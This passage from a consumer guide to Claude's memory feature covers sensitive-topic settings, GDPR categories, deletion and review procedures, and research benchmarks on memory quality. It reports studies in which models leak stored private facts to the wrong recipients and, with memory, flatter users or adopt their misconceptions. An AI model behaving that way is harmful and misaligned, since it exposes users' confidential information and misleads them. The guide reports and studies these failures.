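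Opting in isn't retroactive, so a user who mentioned her gluten allergy in June and turns the setting on in December has to mention it again before Claude saves it. A notice about each sensitive entry appears above the message box, where she can review the entry or change her settings. Older versions of the phone apps don't show this notice, and Claude doesn't save sensitive facts in them. That is better than saving them silently, but it can look like a fault because Claude may save a remark she types on her laptop but not the same remark typed on her phone.

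The setting applies only to memory, and the chat itself stays in the user's history. On a paid plan, chat search might still find the allergy with the setting off. It might also find information that Claude never saves to memory, such as immigration status. Anthropic keeps chats that used linked bank accounts out of chat search, but doesn't mention a similar exception for sensitive subjects. Someone who doesn't want a question about her visa to resurface can ask it in an incognito chat.

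Anthropic says that after a pause, "both your memory and sensitive topics memory will be on". This probably applies only to people who had already opted in, but it's worth checking the switch after unpausing.

### Where Anthropic's descriptions differ

Anthropic has published two different lists of information excluded from Claude's memory. The one in its August announcement includes anything that violates its usage policy, while the one in its Help Center article names financial account numbers instead. The Help Center list was already the same on 31 August, so the difference doesn't come from a later rule change. Both lists give examples and don't claim to be complete, so it's safest to assume that Claude refuses to save anything on either one. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

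Anthropic also describes the effect of turning the setting off in two ways. In the part of the article for all users, Anthropic says that Claude then "removes any sensitive items already saved to memory". In the part for organisation administrators, it says that members can turn sensitive topics off "to stop saving new ones". Both statements were still there on 22 November.

Both statements can be true, since the shorter one may not mention the removal. The explicit statement deserves more weight, so a user who wants to keep her allergy entry shouldn't turn the setting off just to prevent new entries. A user who wants all sensitive entries gone should check Topics after turning the setting off and delete any that remain.

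Anthropic says that declining "the notice" also removes sensitive items already saved, but doesn't specify whether this means the one-time offer or the notice that follows each save. If it means the notice after each save, a user who declines to store one remark about her mood could lose an allergy entry from months earlier. To remove a single item, she is better off deleting it under Topics.

### Ordinary entries that imply something sensitive

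Suppose a project manager has therapy every Tuesday at two o'clock, at a clinic on Harcourt Road. She mentions this in chat while planning her week, and she has left the sensitive-topics setting off. Claude could record the appointment in several ways:

| Possible entry | What it reveals | Would a filter for health topics catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Therapy at the Harcourt clinic, Tuesdays 14:00" | That she is in therapy | Very probably |
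| "At Harcourt Road, Tuesdays 14:00–15:00" | Her treatment, to anyone who knows the address | Perhaps not |
| "Unavailable Tuesdays 13:30–15:30" | A regular commitment | No |

The last entry is as useful for scheduling as the first. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude rewrites a sensitive remark into a harmless one or drops it. If Claude drops it, Cowork might schedule a meeting during her therapy. She can avoid both problems by asking Claude to remember that she is unavailable on Tuesdays from 13:30 to 15:30.

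Entries that are harmless on their own can still reveal something sensitive when combined. The manager might ask Claude to track her parking expenses, which include a car park on Harcourt Road every Tuesday. A month later, Claude reads an email in her inbox that gives the clinic's address, and it can now link her Tuesday parking to the clinic. When she asks Cowork to write to a client about moving a Tuesday meeting, the draft could mention the clinic. No filter could have detected this link when Claude saved the parking expenses, because the email didn't exist yet.

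*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 288 invented cases. Each case spreads a secret over four or five conversations, none of which reveals it alone. The researchers ran the conversations through six memory systems for developers. They then gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, an everyday task that didn't require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts.

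A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the sensitive service, the place and the date. Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the full text of the old conversations and zero when it had no history. The lowest memory-system rate was partly due to forgetting, because the necessary details reached the model in only about 60% of that system's trials.

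Yang and colleagues didn't test Claude, and they designed every case to contain a secret, so the percentages don't predict how often a real user would be exposed. Users can learn more from a separate test, in which removing the clues that connected the records could change whether the model revealed the secret, even though the details themselves were still visible. The project manager could edit "Harcourt Road" out of her parking entry and keep the amounts.

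Deleting one revealing entry may not be enough, though. *DP-MemView* (2026), which proposes a privacy layer between memory and the model, treats a protected fact as something a group of entries can imply. One entry can belong to several groups, so the parking expenses might point to both the therapy and her neighbourhood.

### Special categories in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, also singles out certain subjects. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Article 9(1) prohibits processing "special categories" of it unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual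 orientation.

One exception in Article 9(2) is the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. The opt-in looks a lot like a request for such consent, but Anthropic's help pages don't present it as one. In any case, a user can consent only for herself, so her opt-in doesn't count as a colleague's consent to storing a note about his illness.

Anthropic's categories only partly overlap with the legal ones. Anthropic doesn't name trade union membership, which is a special category under the GDPR. It also bans storing immigration status and account numbers, which the GDPR doesn't list as special categories. Article 10 of the GDPR has separate rules for criminal convictions.

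The law also covers some information that only implies a sensitive fact. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing the names of officials' partners, as Lithuania required, counted as processing special-category data, because a partner's name can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "At Harcourt Road, Tuesdays" could count as health data, even though it doesn't mention health.

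### What assistants have stored

Companies' stated defaults are an imperfect guide to what ends up in memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who had obtained their data under GDPR and donated it to research. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asked.

The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and found explicit requests for only 4% of the entries. They used GPT-4o to check the entries against the GDPR's definitions of special-category data. By this measure, 7% of entries contained such data, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants.

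These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' only 74% of the time on average. Even so, a small share of entries can affect many people. A legal list also leaves out a lot. About half of the entries in the study contained psychological information, such as a note that a user fears failure when making big career decisions. Many people would consider that more private than a gluten allergy, but it's hard to say whether a filter for health topics should catch it.

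In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Replika. They created two fictional people with 83 personal attributes each, from age and diet to surgery and bankruptcy, and worked these into ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats and checked what was left in memory. ChatGPT had kept the most, 67 of the 83 attributes, and Claude had kept the fewest, 26.

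Claude's 26 attributes included every financial one, such as income, net worth and credit score. This fits with Anthropic's list of sensitive topics, which doesn't include income, so people who consider their salary private can't rely on the setting to keep it out of memory. Claude's visible list of memories was fairly complete, with 21 of the 26 attributes. For ChatGPT, asking about individual attributes revealed far more than the visible list did.

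Jarin and colleagues used free accounts in June and July 2026, before the sensitive-topics setting existed and partly before separate entries replaced the daily summary. The daily summary dropped information from deleted chats, so the researchers may have erased some of what Claude had stored, which could help explain its low score. Topics remain after the chats they came from are deleted, so a new test could well find more.

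### What assistants reveal to the wrong person

Storing a fact does little harm if Claude mentions it only where it belongs. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as a flow of information that follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects to tell a doctor about a medication but doesn't expect a landlord to hear about it.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tested whether language models respect such norms by having them write messages on behalf of 10 invented people, with an average of 147 remembered facts each, to recipients such as a bank, an employer or a landlord. GPT-5 labelled which facts were necessary and which were inappropriate for each message. The study kept only the labels that were the same under three simulated attitudes to privacy, from strict to unconcerned.

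| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

One message to a landlord mentioned the tenant's suspended nursing licence, and one to a company's benefits office included a divorce case number. According to Mireshghallah and colleagues, the models usually picked the right subject area but couldn't separate the necessary details from the rest.

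The percentages are higher than the risk in any one message because each model wrote five versions of about 46 messages per person, and a fact counted as revealed if it slipped out even once. If a fact has a 1% chance of slipping out in each message and slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 40 messages is about 33%. With one version per task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The cumulative figure is more relevant for a memory that someone uses for years.

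Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the researchers gave each model every remembered fact, which Claude's memory may not do. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude makes such mistakes in chat or Cowork today. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that the test's released data is missing many labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that some entries make sense only next to others.

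Newer work suggests that training can reduce the problem. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model inappropriately revealed about 26% of facts across 48 of the benchmark's tasks. After training with the paper's method, the figure stayed below 5%.

Users can't retrain Claude, but they can store less in its memory. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more irrelevant private facts to GPT-5's memory, it revealed more of them without including more of the necessary facts in its messages. This is the best argument for leaving the sensitive-topics setting off unless there is a clear use for it.

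Telling the model to be discreet is another option, but the evidence is mixed. In *CIMemories*, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts along with inappropriate ones. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had more success in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They simulated 300 users, each with 80 assistant sessions, and measured how many of 24 personal attributes a model could infer from the accumulated notes. Memory improved the assistant's answers, but over time it also let the model infer more attributes.

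This happened because the assistants brought up earlier facts and guesses, which the users confirmed or left uncorrected. A short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the gain in quality. Filtering what users said or what the assistant stored lost much more of that gain.

The two results probably differ because the tasks do. A loan application needs some personal facts, so a cautious model can easily leave out too much. An assistant giving advice can often do it well without repeating what it knows about the user. Kaneko and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, and used Claude only to play the users and rate the answers. A Claude user could still try a similar line in "Instructions for Claude", asking Claude not to mention personal facts unless the task requires them.

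### Whether to turn the setting on

Anthropic justifies the setting by arguing that a subject can be sensitive to one person and merely useful to another. Its example is a gluten allergy, which Claude can consider when suggesting recipes for the week. The allergy is a good case for memory because it rarely changes, matters every week and would embarrass few people if it appeared where it shouldn't.

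Anthropic describes a single switch for all sensitive topics, so to have Claude remember the allergy, the user also has to let it save remarks about her depression or her vote, and then delete those she doesn't want to keep. She can instead leave the switch off, create a project for meal planning and write the allergy into its instructions, which Claude will have whenever she plans meals there. If the allergy is severe, she should still mention it when she asks for a recipe and check the ingredients herself, since Claude can overlook what it has stored.

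Journalist David Gewirtz raised a different objection in ZDNET. According to The Next Web, he argued that someone who is struggling and wants help may not be reassured by a warning every time they discuss the problem. The notice appears only when Claude saves something, so a long conversation about grief won't necessarily trigger one with every message. But each new detail might trigger one, and a person describing a crisis is likely to give many.

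Removing the notices would be worse, because most people wouldn't know what Claude had kept. Jarin and colleagues recommend showing a notice when something is saved, and would include the purpose, the retention period and the risks, but that much text would make Gewirtz's problem worse. A short notice shown once at the end of a conversation might be a reasonable compromise, although it would give the user less chance to object straight away.

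For now, someone in this position can leave the setting off, and Claude will show only the one-time offer. But she will have to explain a painful situation again in the next conversation. If she wants continuing support, she can write a few sentences about her situation in a project's instructions, which lets her decide exactly what background Claude gets.

Most people with only one or two sensitive facts are probably better off with such instructions than with the switch. The switch makes more sense for someone whose condition affects many parts of life, such as work hours, travel and meals, or whose job involves these subjects. Without it, a parish secretary might find that Claude won't remember ordinary details of her work because they concern religion.

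## Reading, correcting and deleting what is stored

The settings limit which subjects Claude may save, but Claude chooses and words the individual entries, usually without telling the user. Users have to open the list to see what it has saved.

### How to review the list

As of 22 November 2026, the "Manage" button under Settings > Your Claude opens the list of stored memories, according to Anthropic. On accounts with the older layout, it is under Settings > Memory. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* gives the phone apps' path in September as Capabilities > Memory files.

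Anthropic doesn't describe a way to restore an earlier version of a topic, so it helps to make a copy before changing anything. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests asking in a chat, "Write out your memories of me verbatim". The user can save the answer in a file and compare it with the list. Anything in the answer that isn't in the list may come from a project, an old chat or the user's standing instructions.

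The next step is to open each topic and read all of it, since one file can hold several facts and only one may be wrong. Each project's page also has a Memory section, so a thorough review includes those sections.

To correct a topic, the user selects the edit icon and describes the change in a prompt bar, according to Engadget. Claude then edits the text. If the user writes "we changed suppliers in October", Claude has to work out which lines this affects, so it's sensible to read the result. The user can also tell Claude about the correction in an ordinary chat, which is quicker when a mistake turns up during a task, but they may not see the new wording.

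| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Correcting or deleting a topic in the settings | In every conversation from then on |
| Telling Claude in a chat to change or forget something | In the next conversation |
| Deleting a chat | The chat leaves the history immediately, but its topics stay |
| Resetting memory | On confirmation, permanently |
| Importing memory | Shortly after the import |

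After a correction, earlier messages in an open conversation may still contain the old fact, so the user should check the change in a new chat, with a question that doesn't reveal the answer. "Which paper supplier do we use?" is a better test than "Are we still with Hartley?" If Claude names the old supplier, another topic probably still mentions it, or Claude has searched an old chat.

### Deleting a chat leaves its topics in place

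Many people delete a chat after typing something they regret. This also removed the information from the daily summary, but topics remain after the chats they came from are deleted. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Gedächtnis*, calls this the only really surprising part of the feature. The article's examples of what could remain include a client's name, the size of an offer and a staff change that isn't public yet. Cornelißen also notes that trade secrets are on neither of Anthropic's lists of excluded information, so users can't count on a filter to catch them.

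Anthropic's help page from the end of August seemed to contradict itself on whether a memory entry outlasts its chat. Anthropic wrote that all memory would be "retained in accordance with existing chat data retention policies", which suggests that an entry expires along with its chat, but also wrote in the same list that entries remain when a conversation expires or is deleted.

Anthropic most likely copied the first sentence from its description of the daily summary, where it was accurate. The August page had the same sentence in its section on the old system, and by 22 November it appeared only in that section. Anthropic now says that topic entries stay when a chat is deleted, "including under a retention period".

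Some organisations have their own retention period, which also removes old entries or parts of them. Anthropic doesn't mention an expiry date for individual plans, so a topic saved this week could still be there in five years.

### Deleting a topic leaves the chat in place

Suppose the operations manager of a small theatre tells Claude in a chat that Tom, the lighting technician, is leaving in March and that the other staff don't know yet. Claude saves this in a topic called "Staffing". She deletes the entry in December. In January she asks Claude for a spring rota "based on what we discussed before Christmas". Claude searches her old chats, finds the conversation and adds a line to the rota: "Lighting: cover needed after Tom leaves". If she pins up the rota without noticing that line, the other staff will learn that Tom is leaving.

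The search has also brought the fact into a new conversation, where Claude could save it again. Anthropic doesn't say whether deleting an entry stops Claude from saving the same thing later. She should therefore delete the chats first and the topic last:

1. In a new chat, ask Claude to find earlier conversations about lighting staff. The citations in its answer link to those chats and come with an option to delete them. Repeat the search in every project where the subject came up, because chat search doesn't cross project boundaries.
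2. Delete the chats it finds, and then the chat used for the search. On the web, "Chats and tasks" in the left sidebar shows the full history, where she can select several conversations and delete them together.
3. Delete the topic in the settings, and remove the fact from any other topic or project memory that mentions it.
4. To test the result, open a new chat and ask, "What do you know about staff changes this spring?" Then ask Claude to search past chats for the same subject. Afterwards, delete this chat as well and look through Topics once more.

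She has to run the test in an ordinary chat, because in an incognito chat or one with memory off, Claude would find nothing even if she had deleted nothing. Even in an ordinary chat, finding nothing is only moderately reassuring, since Claude may have overlooked the right topic or searched for the wrong words. It's better evidence if the fact is gone from both the list of topics and the chat history. On the Free plan, which has no chat search, deleting the topic should be enough unless the user later upgrades.

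This sequence doesn't remove the fact from files Claude has already made, or from emails and connected folders. Anthropic's own copies also take longer to disappear. Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* gives a period of up to 30 days for removing a deleted chat from the company's back-end systems, but the help pages on memory don't give one for a deleted topic.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user has allowed it to train models on her chats. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from training runs in progress or models already trained. Cornelißen found no statement in Anthropic's official sources on whether the company also trains on memory entries.

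### Reset, backups and lost entries

"Reset memory" deletes every topic and every project's memory, and the user can't undo it. Someone who only wants to clear out a messy general memory would also lose everything Claude has learned in a client's project. The chats stay, so on a paid plan Claude can still find the same facts through chat search. Reset makes sense for someone who wants to start over, but with a dozen topics it's safer to delete the bad ones by hand.

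Users can also request a full data export under Settings > Privacy, on the web or in the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, the download link arrives by email and expires after 24 hours. Anthropic says exports include all memory data, but users can't load an export into another personal account, and Anthropic doesn't describe a way to restore memory from one. For most people, a plain copy of the memory text is more useful, because they can read it easily and give the facts back to Claude if something goes missing.

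Entries sometimes go missing in products like this, and the clearest reports concern ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* quotes a Reddit user whose list of saved memories went blank after ChatGPT added a recipe to it. Several others replied that the same had happened to them. OpenAI's status page describes an incident in which the company had recovered only part of the missing memories for some of the affected users. These failures don't show how likely Claude is to lose a topic, but making a copy of what it has stored takes only a minute.

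The risk of losing memories was probably highest so far when Claude moved from the daily summary to topics. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude forgot something in the move, and the option to export the old memory was due to end on 9 September 2026. Someone who notices a gap now can look for the missing fact in old chats, or in a data export from before the move, which should include the old summary. They can then restore the fact by telling Claude again.

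### Importing memory from another assistant

Since March 2026, Claude has had a tool for importing memory from other assistants. Willison (2026) noted that the feature "is a prompt", which is a fair description of its first half. The user pastes a prompt supplied by Anthropic into another assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, to get a list of everything it has stored or learned about them. The user then pastes the answer into Claude's memory settings on the web or in the desktop app, and Claude turns it into separate entries.

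In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises that importing memories takes less than a minute and that the user's first conversation will feel like their hundredth. On its help page, Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in the imported memories and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic's other help page, however, lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers.

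One model writes the list of facts to import, and Claude then extracts entries from it. Either can make mistakes, and the list may contain a lot of trivia. DeepakNess (2026), a blogger who tried the prompt in Gemini, got back entries about owning a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and using n8n (an automation tool). Gemini had noted n8n after a request for help with expressions. DeepakNess was pleased with how much Gemini had kept, but one request for help doesn't show that someone will still be using a tool next year.

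It's better to shorten the list before pasting it, since old projects and one-off questions are easier to remove from a text file than to find later in a dozen topics. The imported entries also need review, because Claude may have merged or reworded them.

### An example of a review

Suppose the theatre's operations manager opens her memory in December 2026 and finds these 12 topics:

| Topic | What it says | What she does |
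|---|---|---|
| Role | Operations manager at a small theatre | Keeps it |
| Director's update | One page every Friday, figures first | Keeps it |
| Writing style | British spelling, no exclamation marks | Keeps it |
| Answer length | Wants two sentences at most | Corrects it |
| Box office | Sells tickets through Stallside | Updates it |
| Spring season | Three plays, opens 6 March | Adds the poster deadline |
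| Spring plans | Opens 6 March, posters due 15 January | Deletes it |
| Staffing | Tom leaves in March, not announced | Deletes it and the chats |
| Volunteers | About 30, briefing on Saturdays | Keeps it |
| Programmes | Large-print version for every show | Keeps it |
| Budget | One spreadsheet tab per production | Keeps it |
| Venue | 140 seats, no lift to the balcony | Keeps it |

The box office entry is out of date because the theatre changed ticketing companies in October. She has Claude replace the company's name and add "since October 2026", so she can see at the next review how old the information is.

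The entry about answer length is wrong. She once asked for two sentences because she was reading on a train, and Claude took this for a general preference. It is probably the most harmful mistake on the list, since it can make every answer worse and she might never guess why. If she only deletes the entry, Claude could draw the same conclusion the next time she is in a hurry, so she replaces it with "Likes full answers, and asks when she wants a short one".

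The two spring topics agree for now, but if the opening night moves, Claude might update only one of them. The second also contains the poster deadline, so she adds that to "Spring season" before deleting the duplicate.

The stored information about Tom's departure is accurate and might even help Claude with planning. But the news isn't hers to share, and her rotas and emails go to the people who aren't supposed to know. She deletes the chats and then the topic, as described above, and keeps the date in her own diary.

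Reading 12 short entries and fixing these four problems might take her 15 minutes, most of it finding the old chats. A monthly review seems reasonable while she is learning what Claude tends to save. If two reviews in a row turn up nothing important, every three months is probably enough.

It makes sense for a user to check the list straight away after starting a new job, finishing a big project or doing an import. The same applies after she tells Claude something in confidence, because the entry is easiest to recognise that day and she still knows which chat it came from. Someone who asks Claude for a recipe now and then could reasonably wait until an answer contains something odd.

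## Testing whether memory improves the work

A well-kept list of topics is useful only if Claude does better work with it. Anthropic's August announcement includes no figures for accuracy or time saved. Anthropic mentions in its Help Center that it runs safety evaluations of memory, but doesn't give the results there. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other products and researchers' experiments.

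The closest thing to a published result is a set of customer figures for the memory in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers. Anthropic says agents at the online retailer Rakuten made 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, cost 27% less and cut waiting time by 34%. It also says Wisedocs, which uses agents to verify documents, sped up verification by 30%. Anthropic doesn't explain what counted as an error, how many tasks the companies compared or what their agents used before.

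Agents like these do similar jobs over and over, so a lesson from one job can prevent the same error in hundreds of others. Someone who asks Claude for a letter on Monday and a budget on Thursday probably gains less from memory. The figures make it plausible that memory helps with repetitive Cowork tasks, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how much it helps.

Suppose an education officer at a museum tells Claude that school groups can have at most 25 pupils. For this to help her, Claude has to save the limit correctly, retrieve it when she asks for a confirmation letter, replace it when the museum raises it to 30, and ignore it when she asks for a speech for a colleague's leaving party. Researchers have tested all four abilities, mostly with memory systems made for developers.

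### Saving and retrieving facts

Developers of memory systems often report their scores on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversation histories. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores range from about 68% to 85%, and notes that the answer to every question is a fact someone explicitly stated in a conversation. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use such facts sensibly when writing a letter.

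The overall score also hides large differences between types of question, as these results from *MemReader* (2026) show:

| Memory system | Facts from the user | Facts from the assistant | Facts that changed | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 92.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Mem0 | 82.9% | 26.8% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Memobase | 92.9% | 23.2% | 89.7% | 72.4% |

With Mem0 and Memobase, the model could answer only about a quarter of the questions about what the assistant had said. If Claude's memory has the same weakness, Claude will remember the officer's group limit more reliably than a timetable it proposed and she accepted. She can guard against this by asking Claude to remember the timetable once she accepts it.

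Published memory scores can be misleading. MemPalace's developers reported 96.6% on LongMemEval, but *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) explains that this is the share of questions for which at least one of five search results came from the right conversation. The model could still misread that result. The developers had also claimed 100%, but they had fixed the last few errors by looking at specific wrong answers, so they replaced that score with 98.4%, measured on questions they hadn't used for tuning. When MemPalace stored compressed notes instead of the original text, its score fell from 96.6% to 84.2%. Claude's topics are short notes, so they may lose some details too.

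Another problem is that a stronger model can raise the score of a mediocre memory system. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that as context windows grow, results depend more on the model's reasoning and less on the memory's design.

A newer test, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what people do in Cowork. It has 451 questions about what an agent could have learned from hundreds of earlier tasks on websites, such as the steps in a common procedure or a recurring fault to avoid. Without records of those tasks, the best model answered 14.1% of the questions correctly. With them, the best ordinary retrieval system in the comparison reached 48.5%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searched the records as files and reached 69.3%, and the researchers' own version of this approach reached 72.5%.

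That is encouraging for designs in which the model opens files as it needs them, as Claude does in Managed Agents. But Codex took about three minutes per question, which would be annoying in chat. Finding the right records wasn't always enough. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the records containing the answers, it got only 65.3% right, partly because some records were too long for its context window. With short extracts and notes, it got 86.3%.

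### Facts that have changed

A memory system can save a new fact and still answer with the old one. *SAGE* (2026) analysed 39 wrong answers to questions about updated facts. In 36 cases, the system had stored the right memories and could have reached them, but they weren't among the ten results the model read. In one case, a person's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the system retrieved an older record of an improvement and the model described the person's health as "Highly Positive". In an example from *MemLens* (2026), a small model named hummus as the user's favourite dip after the user had switched to spinach artichoke.

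Claude can avoid some of these errors by overwriting the old fact in a topic, but a change can also make another entry wrong even if it doesn't refer to that entry.

*STALE* (2026) tests such indirect conflicts with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Models sometimes recognised that a memory was out of date but then failed to act on the newer information. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. They found it especially hard to handle changes that made several other facts wrong.

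Suppose the museum moves school visits from a basement studio to a ground-floor gallery. The officer tells Claude about the new room, but another topic in its memory still lists school visits as having no step-free access. If she then asks Claude to draft a reply to a teacher whose pupil uses a wheelchair, it might wrongly write that the pupil can't take part.

The paper proposes a system that, when it saves a new fact, works out which old memories that fact affects. This improved results substantially. Users can do something similar by asking Claude, "Which of your notes about school visits does this change make wrong?" A test of memory should also mark an answer down for using the old fact, even if the answer includes the new one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) does this in its Memora test, where a correct answer has to combine facts from several conversations and avoid those that are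 no longer valid.

### Personal details that don't belong in an answer

Whether Claude should use a memory depends on the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food. That preference is irrelevant when the user asks about the weather but may be useful when they order dinner. If the user is also vegetarian, the dinner has to be vegetarian.

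Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 500 invented cases. In each case, the model received a question and between 4 and 16 remembered facts about the user. In 200 cases the facts were irrelevant to the question, in another 200 they included a belief or trait that shouldn't affect the answer, and in the remaining 100 the model needed them. These are the failure rates for some of the models:

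| Model | Used irrelevant facts | Deferred to the user's beliefs or traits | Missed useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Opus 4.5 was the best of the 18 models at using facts it needed. GPT-5.2 was the best at ignoring facts it didn't need, but it missed useful facts more than ten times as often as Opus 4.5. Testing only whether Claude remembers things would not show how well it ignores irrelevant facts.

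The rates are much higher than a user should expect in ordinary work, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail. For the first two kinds of failure, they also counted a case as failed if even one of three answers was bad. The particular memories still mattered, because failures became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers swapped memories at random between cases. The Claude models tested date from autumn 2025, and Anthropic has released several newer ones.

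Users can tire of an assistant that keeps returning to the same preference, even a relevant one. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests for this "personalization fatigue". If the museum officer once asked for a pirate-themed worksheet, she probably doesn't want pirates on every worksheet.

### Whether memory makes a model too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. Memory could make this worse by giving the model information about what the user would like to hear.

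Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or imply that the person had done something wrong.

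Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers 36% of the time without any context, and adding a memory profile raised the rate by 33 percentage points. The increase was 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. When Claude received the full conversations instead of the profile, the increase was only 2 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the profile's accompanying instruction to personalise mattered more than the information about the user.

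A larger test showed a much smaller effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to make a model agree with an invented user, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause.

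Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, studied what happens when a memory contains the user's mistake. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morality, they generated a conversation in which the user expressed a plausible misconception. Each model then answered the question with either the full conversation or the notes that a memory system had made from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

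Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% of the time with notes from Mem0. GPT-5.2's switching rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2% on moral questions, but only from 1.1% to 3.5% on scientific and medical ones.

The notes were often the problem. Mem0 kept an average of only 47 tokens per moral conversation, and these mostly recorded what the user had said. Whether the assistant had objected therefore made almost no difference, and the model then read the user's opinion without the assistant's objections.

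The four results for Claude are hard to compare directly:

| Study | Claude model | What the model remembered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Sonnet 4 | Profile from two weeks of chats | 33 points more agreement |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Short profile of an invented user | 0.3 points more agreement |
| Bensal and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | Notes on the user's mistaken view | Rise from 1.6% to 40.2% |
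| Pulipaka and colleagues | Opus 4.5 | Beliefs and traits in cases chosen to provoke failure | Failure in 87.5% of cases |

What the memory contained probably explains a lot of the difference. Opus 4.6 learned who the user was, while Sonnet 4.6 read the user's opinion on the very question it had to answer. That doesn't explain the large effect of the general profiles on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4 is an older model and the advice questions had no single correct answer. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, although that comparison didn't test memory.

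None of these researchers tested the memory in Claude's apps. Their results suggest that it is fairly safe for a user to store a job title or a preferred format, but much riskier to store an opinion on a question she still wants Claude to judge.

The same influence can also help. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations was right, memory led models to correct 72–87% of their wrong answers on moral questions and roughly 40% on scientific and medical ones, depending on the memory system. So an expert who tells Claude about her field may well get better answers. But a model reading a short note often can't distinguish an expert's knowledge from a confident mistake.

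### Remedies researchers have tested

Better notes helped more than warnings. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake 41.0% of the time with ordinary Mem0 notes. Warning it that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%, but also slightly reduced accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes reduced the rate to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%, neither of which harmed recall.

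Claude's old daily summary may therefore have had an advantage over separate entries, if it recorded Claude's objections along with the user's views. But old and new claims can pile up in summaries, and Bensal and colleagues don't recommend simply switching to them. A user can get some of the benefit by asking Claude to save both sides, for example "I think Saturday workshops lose money, but the 2025 figures don't clearly support this".

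Admitting a mistake also helps. When the user accepted the assistant's correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. If someone changes her mind but silently drops the subject, her old opinion stays in memory, so it is better to tell Claude plainly.

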